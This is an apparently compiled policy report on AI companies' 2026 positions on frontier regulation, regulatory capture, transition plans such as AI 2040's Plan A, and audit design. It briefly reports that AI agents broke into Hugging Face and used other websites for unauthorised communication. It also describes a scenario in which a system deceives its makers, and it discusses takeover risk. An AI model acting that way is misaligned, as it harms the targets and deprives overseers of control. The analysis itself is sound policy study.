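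On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to require common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company also asked for evaluations that models would have to pass before release. OpenAI did not name a federal bill it supported, although the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits and emergency orders, had been in the House since July.

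NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day, including some it had lobbied against. Two of them make up the state's new framework for independent auditing. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on independence and record-keeping. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

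OpenAI endorsed four California bills after the legislature had passed them, too late for its support to help them there. Governor Newsom signed two of them the day OpenAI endorsed them. One of the other two would mainly apply to makers of synthetic DNA, who would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The fourth would require child safety audits of companion chatbots.

### The call to slow down

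In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it placed no duty on the companies.

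Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and that agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

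Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not findings that made it look bad. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others check the company's work is different from slowing down, which in Amodei's plan always depends on someone else.

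The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that companies could start without waiting for a new law. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, approved of the direction and pointed to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would develop tests and work with federal agencies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology. None of them promised to slow down by a particular amount.

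### What the same companies opposed

A company gives up little by endorsing regulation, so it helps to compare these endorsements with what the companies and their allies were fighting in the same year.

| Company | What it asked for or endorsed | How binding it would be | What the company or its allies opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Outside tests and a government power to block models; embedded evaluators | A law for the first, a promise for the second | A pause in AI development |
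| OpenAI | National testing, assessment and reporting rules; embedded evaluators | A law for the first, a promise for the second | Separate state AI rules, including some of the bills it now supports |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body for frontier AI | Would depend on its powers | Connecticut's SB 5, which the trade group CCIA fought |
| xAI | Amodei's essay, in three words | Not at all | Colorado's AI Act, which xAI challenged in court |

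Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to. The Connecticut and Colorado laws mostly concern how businesses use AI, for example in hiring, so a company can oppose them and still want safety rules for the most powerful models. CCIA also represents many companies besides Google. According to Keith, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that the industry wanted one consistent national approach and that preemption was not an objective "for its own sake".

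OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its calls for regulation, because its president had helped fund a super PAC that fought stricter state laws. The company said it had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Private lobbying would be a better guide to companies' positions, but outsiders rarely see it. In 2024, Wei and colleagues noted that many AI companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

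### Four explanations and what they predict

A company might ask for regulation because it is sincerely worried, because the rules would hurt its rivals, because it hopes weak rules will prevent strong ones, or because it fears lawsuits or public anger. Each motive should lead it to support different provisions.

| Motive | What the company should support | What it should resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
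| Sincere concern | Costly limits that bind every developer, including itself | Rules that add work without reducing danger |
| Advantage over rivals | Fixed costs, licences and restrictions on open models | Exemptions for smaller companies |
| Weak rules before strong ones | Duties it already meets, and federal law that overrides stricter state law | Powers to block a model |
| Fear of lawsuits | Legal protection for companies that follow the rules | Liability on top of regulation |
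| Fear of public anger | Visible promises soon after a scandal | Costly duties that few voters would notice |

Anthropic supports giving the government a power to block models, which could be used against Anthropic's own products. That does not fit a wish for weak rules, and neither does its position on state law. In a second essay, from late 2026, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies and in return get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company that mainly feared liability would probably ask for something similar.

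But Anthropic also has ways to limit the burden these rules would place on it. It wants the blocking power restricted to four risks, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. These restrictions are reasonable, since an administration could otherwise use the power against companies it disliked, but each one also gives a developer's lawyers another point to contest. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

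The voluntary commitment has also been hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that developers have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, to protect trade secrets. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions. If he is right, even a company that supports a disclosure law may treat compliance as a formality.

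OpenAI's position is consistent with several motives. The evaluation requirements it proposed could be strict if the government could stop a model that failed, or mild if developers only had to run the tests and publish the results. The company also said it would keep supporting state AI legislation until Congress acted, which leaves open whether it would want a federal law to override state laws. It had previously asked for federal rules instead of state rules.

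The timing of OpenAI's call for regulation doesn't show why the company made it either. In the weeks before, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Reuters reported that the company's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. A company would have spoken up then whether it feared public anger or had just seen frightening evidence of what its systems could do. OpenAI could have had both reasons, and its executives may have had different ones.

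Companies in other industries also changed their positions when they expected refusal to bring worse rules. In June, Amodei described the public backlash against unregulated AI as part of a "window of opportunity" for legislation. He was using the threat of public anger to argue for rules rather than giving in to it, but the same anger may have made other companies more willing to listen.

### The charge that safety rules are capture

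David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, replied to Amodei that developers who fear superintelligence could agree not to build it. Demanding their preferred rules in return, he wrote, would look like blackmail. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Stigler answered this decades ago when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them.

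Safety rules could benefit the leading developers in at least three ways. The simplest is that some compliance costs are fixed, so they are the same for small and large companies. A $10 million yearly audit would add 1 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, but 20 percent to those of a start-up that spends $50 million. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established companies could meet such burdens and that developers of open models, who compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, might suffer most.

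An agreement to slow down could also save developers money. Suppose three developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with one another. If all three halved their spending, each would save $20 billion and keep its place in the market. They would need to prevent a fourth company from overtaking them. Amodei has written that regulation is the most effective way to slow progress because it also binds companies unwilling to cooperate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by any other name".

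The companies would also help decide what counts as safe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, objected that a handful of developers would not solve AI safety in private, although his company asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. Accenture might hesitate to offend a client paying that much, even if Anthropic could not edit its findings.

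Dickinson argues that, whatever anyone's motives, lawmakers cannot predict how a new technology will develop, so rules written for it tend to go out of date and protect the companies that helped write them. He would rely mainly on general laws, such as those that let people sue whoever harms them. Developers would still have to pay for some of the damage they caused, but courts would usually act only after the damage was done.

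Sacks's argument is the weakest of these because a company that stops alone gives up its business while its competitors continue. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, describes this pressure not to slow down alone. Developers could try to agree among themselves, as Sacks suggests, but antitrust law may forbid it. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would therefore ask the government for help, but so would companies that wanted to form a cartel.

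The objection about fixed costs is stronger, but it does not fit the two companies' requests very well. OpenAI wants rules only for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and says the rules should not restrict open models. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. A company trying to keep start-ups out would want the rules to cover them. The FRONTIER Act would also not apply to most start-ups, since it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

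Such exemptions may not last. Ball points out that today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so a fixed computing threshold eventually applies to smaller companies that cannot afford to comply. He suggests regulating large AI companies instead of particular models, as SB 53's revenue test partly does.

Limited evidence suggests that AI companies seldom lobby for barriers to entry. Competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. On the EU's Digital Omnibus, the companies asked for delays and exemptions, and campaigners documented no requests for a licence that would keep competitors out.

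In early 2024, one expert interviewee said that AI developers were not yet using regulation to protect their market position because they had not managed to turn AI into a successful business. That reason no longer holds. Anthropic, for example, now has a much larger business to protect. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July.

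Another interviewee said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. This explanation fits the current proposals better. Anthropic, for example, already tests its models. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop competitors from copying American models. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

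But he asked for a testing and auditing regime in his 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, when Anthropic was much smaller than Google. The rules would probably have been a heavier burden for Anthropic then, so a wish to protect its lead is unlikely to be his original reason for supporting them. That wish could still influence which details he supports today.

The people who call safety rules regulatory capture have interests of their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI developers emphasise security because they plan to sell security products, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if those developers slowed down. Wei and colleagues list Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, among the companies whose complaints about capture seem to serve their own interests.

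Critics with a stake in the outcome can still be right, so it is again better to judge each side by the provisions it supports. Someone who objects only to barriers to entry should accept strict rules for the largest developers if the rules exempt start-ups and allow for open models. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to SB 1047 does not show whether the firm would accept such rules, because that bill spared most start-ups but could have discouraged large developers from releasing open models. SB 53 is a better test, since it has no ban on releasing a model and its heaviest duties apply only to large companies. Yet Leading the Future, which the firm's founders helped fund, wants national rules that would override stricter state laws.

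## What do published AI transition plans assume about industry?

Most published plans for a safe transition to advanced AI assume that companies will comply once a government decides to restrain them. The plans differ on why a government would do so over the companies' objections. Some rely on citizens pressing their representatives, and others on security officials or a crisis that changes many minds at once.

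### A slowdown that starts with a leak

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. It has two endings, and humanity survives only in the one where the United States slows down.

In that ending, a whistleblower reveals that the leading company's newest system may be deceiving its makers. A committee of officials and company leaders votes to slow down and bring in outside researchers. The president then moves rival companies' computing power to the leading company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

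The government overrides most of the industry but strengthens one company, whose executives help make the decision. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the ending to a "hail mary pass", written to show that a good outcome was possible in theory.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The announcement calls the scenario's main storyline, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction".

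*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which accepts. All new training runs stop while each country checks where the other's chips are. Research restarts in 2030, pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and moves carefully towards superintelligence from 2040.

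Companies would stay in private hands and keep selling AI, but they could train models only in monitored data centres, below a ceiling that the two governments would raise together. They would also have to reveal "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

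Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. Giving up research secrets would cost the leading companies much more, because dozens of competitors could catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, says this would mean "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into wiping out extremely valuable intellectual property. The writer expects governments to settle for something narrower, based on outside audits.

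Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. China can therefore cheat, and the authors worked hard on how to catch it. American companies would mostly resist by influencing the American government, but the story is written so that this government chooses well.

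Alexander writes that the two countries would "simply tell these companies and factories" to supply chips only to licensed customers. Nvidia's long campaign to sell chips to China suggests that it would resist such an order.

The authors consider companies' influence in Plan C, a scenario they reject. The leading American company grudgingly pauses, but its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their computing power on safety research and stay comfortably ahead of China, and the race resumes. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that spreading AI among many companies would keep "megacorporations" with armies of AIs from manipulating elections. So the authors recognise the danger of corporate influence, but Plan A removes it only after the government has acted.

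### Bans, caps and deterrence

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Developers of powerful systems would need licences from national regulators, and countries would then build an international system to enforce the limits.

ControlAI campaigns for this through *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which asks citizens and organisations to contact lawmakers, officials and the media in their own countries. Each country would pass its own rules first, and enough of them would then agree on a treaty. *Designing the DIP*, also by ControlAI, criticises existing plans as secretive, slow and undemocratic.

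In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. His proposed training cap, 10²⁷ operations, is ten times the threshold at which SB 1047 would have applied. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, all three together, would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Companies could still sell what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", such as systems for a particular scientific task, just as DuPont had other products to sell in place of CFCs, although Tool AI might earn them less.

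The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop large training runs, ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and inspect chips to check compliance. The team accepts that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

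*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on governments deterring one another from racing ahead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They also want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists and hostile states.

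Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that such limits are necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to learn to use them. They prefer measures that make society more resilient, such as better cyber defences and incident reporting.

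The table simplifies each plan.

| Plan | Who must act | What makes them act | What companies must do | How it deals with companies' power | If governments do not act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US president and a committee of officials and executives | A leak and public alarm | The leader rebuilds its system, and rivals give up computing power | The leading company shares in the decision | The race continues and AI takes over |
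| *AI 2040*, Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Alarming advances and an election about AI | Publish research and train under a monitored ceiling | Many companies catch up with the leaders | Most likely a race to superintelligence |
| *A Narrow Path* and the Direct Institutional Plan | National governments, then a treaty body | Citizens and campaigners | Get licences and not build superintelligence | Campaigners brief lawmakers directly | Superintelligence nobody can control |
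| *Superintelligence Strategy* | National security agencies | Fear of rival states | Secure their models and help track chips | Security officials take more of the decisions | Dangerous AI spreads, or a rival attacks |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The US and China, then others | Realising that nobody could control the result | Stay under the caps and build tools | Liability makes dangerous systems less profitable | Companies race to build AI that replaces people |
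| MIRI's draft agreement | A coalition led by the US and China | Political will that does not yet exist | Stop large training runs and some research | Its authors accept the cost to industry | The race continues |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Regulators and organisations that use AI | Evidence of particular harms | Report more about their systems | Its authors warn that strict controls concentrate power | More harm, but time to adapt |

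### What is supposed to overcome the opposition?

ControlAI relies most on public pressure, and Plan A needs some of it for the 2028 election. In November 2026, voters in dozens of towns beat the industry in direct votes on data centres. Voters have had much less success when a legislature has to act. The British government still opposes ControlAI's bill, even though dozens of MPs and peers support a ban.

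Public pressure can also fail for reasons unrelated to companies. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (June 2026), Hashim expected the Obernolte–Trahan draft to stall partly because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms.

Companies and their allies can also accept a popular law while discouraging the next one. When CNBC asked whether Leading the Future opposed state laws, Josh Vlasto, a strategist for the group, pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. Yet the group had campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act.

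*Superintelligence Strategy* and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depend on national-security authority. The Commerce Department used existing powers to act quickly after the Nvidia scandal in 2026, but the president had earlier allowed chip sales to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia.

Companies can use the security argument themselves. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". About six weeks later, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that this story of a race with China benefits the companies that promote it. An official who believes the story may use emergency powers to help them develop AI faster.

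Aguirre answers that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something it can't control. That gives security officials a reason to want limits, but only if they believe control will fail. Companies will have a strong incentive to tell them it won't, and the companies hold much of the technical evidence.

Amodei's September essay puts the most weight on agreement among companies, but the rivals who praised it made no specific commitment to slow down. Plan A anticipated this problem, since the voluntary pause in its Plan C collapses when competitors catch up.

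The most important assumption in Plan A, and probably in MIRI's draft, is that a shock will occur. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready gets to shape it. In *AI 2040*, several "Mythos moments" convince the government that it is losing control. The name comes from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Mowshowitz says nobody would have believed the White House's response to that model a few months beforehand. He also cites the Covid pandemic, when lockdowns and huge cash payments quickly became policy after seeming impossible. He did not predict the payments but thinks people should have been able to.

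The cases in earlier sections partly support this assumption. The ozone hole helped change DuPont's position, but the Environmental Protection Agency already had proposals for limiting CFCs. After the AI break-ins of July 2026, the first agreement between the White House and the leading companies was voluntary. A crisis seems to help most when officials already have the legal power to act, or a bill close to passing. Companies can also prepare for a crisis, and they have more staff to write a proposal that suits them.

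A shock might also push a government to go further than Plan A. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a president who thought the companies were too powerful wouldn't simply take them over, since angry voters might prefer the simplest solution. The commenter wanted the authors to at least list their political assumptions.

### If AI is a normal technology

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies' ability to block a halt or a cap matters much less. Such limits would do little good, and they could leave a few licensed companies in control of AI. A government could respond to each harm as it appeared, and a law that came three years late would usually still be useful.

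The approach in *AI as Normal Technology* still needs some government action, such as reporting rules and whistleblower protection. Companies have accepted rules like these more readily than bans, as the passage of SB 53 showed. Industry opposition therefore threatens this approach least, but the approach is a good guide only if the paper's forecast of slow change is correct. The paper came out more than a year before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and its argument about the pace of change has to account for what such systems can now do.

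Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the dispute over Plan A depends on this forecast. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the critics' position makes sense if AI is a normal technology but makes no sense if superintelligence could arrive by 2030. He is unsure which is true. He proposes that both sides should agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and then wait to see whether any of those events occur.

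Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already rushed ahead despite many events they once considered warning signs. Companies could also dispute whether a trigger had been met. For instance, if unemployment reached 26 percent during a recession, they could say that AI was not the cause.

### When a plan need not be a forecast

Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen, which is a good reply to the complaint that governments will never do this. A doctor can likewise tell a patient to stop smoking while knowing that most patients won't. Whatever the tobacco companies do, the advice is correct if stopping would make the patient healthier.

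This reply works when people use a plan as a standard. Alexander describes Plan A as a floor, meaning that if a politician proposes something else, voters can ask whether it leads anywhere better. Writing a plan can also help people find what is missing. While working on the scenario, the authors realised that the pause they wanted between the United States and China would need verification technology that did not exist, so they moved its development earlier in the story.

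They call this method "scenario scrutiny" and argue that many policy proposals look less convincing once someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the proposals succeed. The same test would be useful for industry opposition. A scenario could include the lobbying campaign against the 2029 deal, the lawsuits over research secrets and the senators who might block a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

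The reply is weaker when authors also advise people where to put their time and money. A health ministry choosing between an anti-smoking campaign and a vaccination programme needs to know how many people each would reach. Most of these plans come with such advice. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is itself a call to action, and MIRI's team suggests immediate steps towards its agreement. Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the verification technology for Plan A.

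Kokotajlo advises hardware experts to build verification devices and policy experts to start with smaller measures. These include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies may use for research, perhaps to 20 percent. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month.

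Hamamoto reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent and of Plan D, a near-maximum-speed race, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for the broader category of Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

A plan with low odds can still be worth the effort. Eli Lifland, another author, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) at 72 percent under Plan A, 45 percent under domestic regulation without a deal, and 25 percent under the race.

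If a campaign makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and the race one point less likely, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.47 points (0.72 − 0.25). The same shift from the race to domestic regulation adds 0.20 points. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore the better choice if the same effort would raise its probability at least 43 percent as much as it would raise the probability of domestic regulation (0.20 ÷ 0.47).

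Industry opposition affects this comparison. If companies fought the loss of their research secrets so hard that Plan A's odds were three times harder to move, domestic regulation would be the better investment. If they were only twice as hard to move, Plan A would still be slightly better. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the estimates, so the calculation is too uncertain to determine which campaign to fund. But it shows why anyone using a plan to allocate money, rather than only to learn what would be safe, needs an estimate of industry resistance.

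The two campaigns also overlap. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, so work on domestic rules could be a step towards Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, also an author, considers Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, because verification and strong transparency would help even if governments implemented the rest badly. The METR employee describes METR's audit work as preparation for whichever weaker version governments adopt.

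This is the best defence of Plan A as a guide to effort, since it doesn't require companies to lose every fight. The defence is weaker for plans that need nearly everyone to comply. MIRI's agreement would fail at its main purpose if it allowed the most powerful companies to keep training.

*The current bottleneck is political will* argues that political will is missing, rather than more research. It says that many basic safety practices have been known from the start, but competitive pressure keeps companies from adopting them, so governments have to enforce them. If that is right, learning how to pass a modest rule over companies' opposition adds more than another detailed treaty design.

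## Which designs for restraint best withstand industry pressure?

The best-tested protection against industry pressure is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. When researchers tried this in India, along with a few related changes, auditors reported much more honestly and factories polluted less. Illinois, the only US state that requires audits of frontier developers, still lets each developer hire its own auditor. There is less evidence for the other designs, and companies can get around all of them.

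### Auditors the company does not choose

An auditor who hopes a company will hire them again has a reason to report good news. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify dishonest auditors. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

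Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a randomly chosen 233 of 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors.

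Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new system also cut pollution by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Gujarat made random assignment a statewide rule in 2015.

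The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. Engineers can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but an AI auditor often has to make a judgment, such as whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. A second team could still repeat some of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The experiment also relied on a regulator that often punished factories when it had evidence of violations, and honest audits would probably change much less if officials ignored them.

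Illinois's SB 315 bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This removes the most obvious kind of pressure, but auditors still want to keep their clients. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five years. The auditor receives the first fee whatever it finds, but the other $20 million depends on the developer rehiring it. Registering auditors, as California's AB 1405 does, may exclude unqualified ones, but qualified auditors also want to be rehired.

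A government could instead charge developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. Companies could still offer auditors jobs or consulting work, and they could prepare for the audit. Factories in Gujarat knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could have run their pollution controls only on those days. A developer could give the auditor a safer version of a model than the one it uses internally.

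### Rules on contact between officials and companies

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* (2013), which the treaty's members adopted in 2008, call for officials to deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation.

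Most governments have done little of what the guidelines recommend. Fooks, Smith and colleagues checked 24 of the recommendations in 155 countries and found that governments had implemented 16 percent of them (*Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, 2017). Much of this implementation came from older conflict-of-interest laws. New rules usually covered only the health ministry and did not mention groups acting for the industry, so a tobacco company could approach the finance ministry or send a trade association. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers relied mainly on documents and few governments answered their emails.

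With no national policy in place, some Indian states adopted their own contact rules. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 of these states and found that only six or seven had an oversight committee that had met or taken action (the paper's text and table differ). In nine states, few officials outside the health department knew the rules existed. But officials and campaigners said the rules had reduced visible interference and helped some agencies refuse the industry's money.

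It is harder to show that such rules lead to stronger policy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, compared 30 countries and found weaker tobacco control where the industry interfered more. The rules may help, or governments that already want strict tobacco laws may be more likely to keep companies out. Resistance to the industry can also weaken when the government changes. New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd in an international ranking of such resistance after a new government reversed the country's tobacco policies, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025).

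Birhane and colleagues want binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies, partly because of the experience with tobacco. The full tobacco rule would fit AI badly, because officials need information about AI models that only their developers can provide. In the United States, a ban on contact would also run into the constitutional right to petition the government. A narrower rule could require every department to publish its meetings with AI companies and anyone those companies pay. It would have to cover the commerce and defence departments, where a company is likely to find more sympathy than at a safety regulator.

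### Giving outsiders a formal role

When only a regulator and a company negotiate, they can agree on something weak without anyone else finding out. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes letting a public-interest group see all the information the regulator has, join the negotiations, and sue a company that breaks the law, as the regulator can. A company would then have to win over both the group and the agency. Because it might succeed, Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the role.

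Their case is mostly theoretical, but US environmental law includes part of the idea. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has allowed citizens to sue polluters, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to do something the law requires.

The new state laws on frontier AI give outsiders much less power to enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, and California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. A campaign group that discovered a developer had ignored its safety plan could complain to the attorney general but could not seek the penalty itself.

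Under tripartism, as Ayres and Braithwaite call their system, a company could claim that most of its documents are trade secrets or send a small group more documents than it can read. It could also support a friendlier group, just as Meta's 2024 letter on EU rules relied partly on supporters with ties to the company. A public-interest group would therefore need to disclose its donors and have enough money to employ people who understand AI.

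### Staff and research that companies do not pay for

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government so that officials depend less on what companies tell them. This could include fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops tests and standards. They also want universities, think tanks and auditors to have funding from outside the industry, and academics to have the computing power to study large models without a company's help.

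One interview study suggests limiting the jobs officials can take after leaving government. One of its interviewees said that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics offices don't know the field well. But strict limits could deter the experts government most needs.

Wei and colleagues call their suggestions preliminary and did not test any of them. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would do enough to limit the industry's influence, so expertise within government may matter more. It could also be fairly cheap. Paying a hundred specialists $500,000 each a year, far above normal government pay, would cost $50 million annually, roughly twice what Meta spends on lobbying in Washington.

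Companies could still hire away the best of these specialists or lobby Congress to cut the agency's budget. Opponents of a law usually have to win a vote to repeal it, but Congress has to approve most agencies' budgets every year. The difficulty of changing the status quo therefore protects an agency's legal powers better than its staff. A levy on developers that went straight to the agency would make its budget harder to cut.

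### Duties that start automatically

If an official decides which companies a rule covers, each company can lobby for an exemption. A fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ training operations, removes that decision. A fixed start date, like the ones the European Parliament wanted for the AI Act's delayed high-risk rules, also removes the decision about when a rule takes effect, which companies could otherwise influence.

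Companies can still lobby over where lawmakers set the threshold. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the EU AI Act's computing threshold so that it would cover fewer models. But after the threshold became law, the 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

The bigger problem is that computing thresholds age quickly. Ball estimated in 2025 that AI algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, two years later developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations using about 6 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Ball adds that some thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run.

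A threshold based on a company's spending should stay useful for longer. A law could also cover, for example, the five developers that spent the most on computing the previous year, a list that would update without a new vote. Companies might then move spending to a partner or subsidiary, so the law would have to count affiliated companies' spending together.

### More than one government

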